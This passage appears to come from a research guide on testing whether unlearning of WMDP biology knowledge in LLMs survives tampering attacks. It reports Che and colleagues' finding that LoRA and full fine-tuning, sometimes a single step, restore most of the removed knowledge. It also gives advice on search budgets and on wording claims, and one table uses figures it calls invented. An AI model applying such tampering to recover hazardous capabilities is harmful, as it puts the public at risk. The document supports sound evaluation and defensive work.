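Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran a much wider test. They used eight methods to unlearn WMDP's biology material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added TAR's public model, for a total of 65 models. They then applied 11 kinds of attack, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activations. The six included LoRA and full fine-tuning,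 each in four configurations.

The table shows the best checkpoint of each method. The original model scored 70% on the biology questions and 0.78 on MT-Bench, a test of written answers.

| Method | Unlearned with | Before attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | LoRA | 25% | 67% | 0.13 |
| ELM | LoRA | 24% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | LoRA | 26% | 66% | 0.76 |
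| RMU | Full | 26% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | Full | 32% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | Full | 29% | 65% | 0.71 |
| PB&J | Full | 31% | 64% | 0.78 |
| TAR | Full | 28% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except the one unlearned with TAR. The models unlearned with LoRA ended slightly higher than the rest, but each method was tested either with LoRA or without it, never both, so the difference could come from the methods rather than from LoRA. Several attacks were very short. A single step of full fine-tuning on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one step is very unlikely to have taught the models that much biology.

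TAR resisted attacks best, but its low MT-Bench score shows that it had trouble writing coherent text. Che and colleagues combine knowledge removal and damage to general ability in one score. TAR lost 42 points on the biology questions and about 38 on a weighted average of three ability tests. A perfect method would lose 45 points on the biology questions and none on the ability tests, so TAR scores (42 − 38)/45, or 0.09 out of 1. Che and colleagues report that one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's accuracy by more than ten points, but their table of best results shows a rise of only eight. They don't say in the text which family the attack came from.

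Che and colleagues also checked how well the success of one attack predicts the success of another across the 65 models. Prompt attacks were closely correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97). Tampering attacks were less correlated, and results varied a good deal even among full fine-tuning attacks. When the researchers grouped attacks by the similarity of their results, LoRA was further from full fine-tuning than prompt attacks were from attacks on internal activations. This is direct evidence against substituting one family for the other.

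The difference between the LoRA and full fine-tuning results isn't evidence that LoRA is the stronger attack, or that the low-rank restriction caused the difference. The closest pair of configurations used the same kind of text, the same number of examples and 16 steps each, but LoRA's learning rate was only five times that of full fine-tuning. Neither attack family's learning rate was tuned. The 65 models are also less varied than 65 separately trained models would be, because nearly all are successive checkpoints of eight training runs on one base model.

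Even a high correlation wouldn't make one attack a safe substitute for the other. If LoRA always recovered 20 points more than full fine-tuning, the two would correlate perfectly, but a tester who ran only full fine-tuning would still underestimate the danger every time. The higher of the two scores was more informative in this study. It matched or exceeded the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and a separate attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on 60.

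### What wide testing costs

The full procedure takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a developer with one finished model. Testing 40 configurations in each family takes 80 runs. Repeating the best three from each family with five seeds adds 30, and attacking the never-trained control with the best configuration from each adds 10. At 500 steps per run, the 120 runs take 60,000 steps, somewhat more than the 48,000 attack steps TAR simulates during training. A study of a method, with both kinds of unlearning, would need nearly twice as many runs.

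Most weak defences won't need the large search, because one successful attack disproves a claim of resistance. The tester can start with a single step of full fine-tuning and a short LoRA run, then move to longer attacks only if the model resists both. Defences that seem to work do need the large search, but they are rare enough to justify the effort.

Researchers who can't test both attack families can still publish a narrower claim. "Resists full fine-tuning for up to 500 steps" is useful to someone comparing methods, as long as the researchers state that LoRA is untested. It isn't enough to justify releasing weights, because the developer can't recall them if a LoRA attack succeeds. If the budget allows only 40 runs before such a release, it is better to do 20 with each family than all 40 with one.

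### Reporting the results

The following table uses invented figures to show how a tester might report a complete comparison. The original model scores 70% on the forget-set questions, and the two unlearned models and the control each score 26% before the attack.

| Unlearning | Attack | Highest peak in five runs | Median peak | Median final score | Change in general ability | Control's highest peak |
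|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 33% | 31% | 30% | −1 point | 30% |
| Full | LoRA | 61% | 57% | 55% | −2 points | 31% |
| LoRA | Full | 59% | 52% | 50% | −2 points | 30% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 64% | 60% | 60% | −1 point | 31% |

With a pass mark of five points above the control, the fully unlearned model resists full fine-tuning but not LoRA, so its resistance doesn't carry over. The model unlearned with LoRA resists neither attack, so it provides no evidence on whether resistance carries over. The tester should list the search ranges, the number of trials and the configuration behind each peak beside the table.

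The wording of the claim should then follow the result for each model.

| Outcome | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|
| Both attacks stay below the pass mark | "Resisted full fine-tuning and LoRA at the tested ranks, within the stated budget." |
| Only LoRA exceeds it | "Resisted full fine-tuning but not LoRA. Resistance did not carry over." |
| Only full fine-tuning exceeds it | "Resisted LoRA at the tested ranks but not full fine-tuning." |
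| Both attacks exceed it | "Not robust to relearning within the stated budget." |
| Full fine-tuning stays below it and nobody ran LoRA | "Resisted full fine-tuning within the stated budget. Resistance to LoRA is unknown." |
| The unlearned model and the control both rise by about the same amount | "The attack taught the material. The test found no clear sign of recovery." |
| General ability was near guessing before the attack | "The model had collapsed. The test does not support a claim of robust unlearning." |
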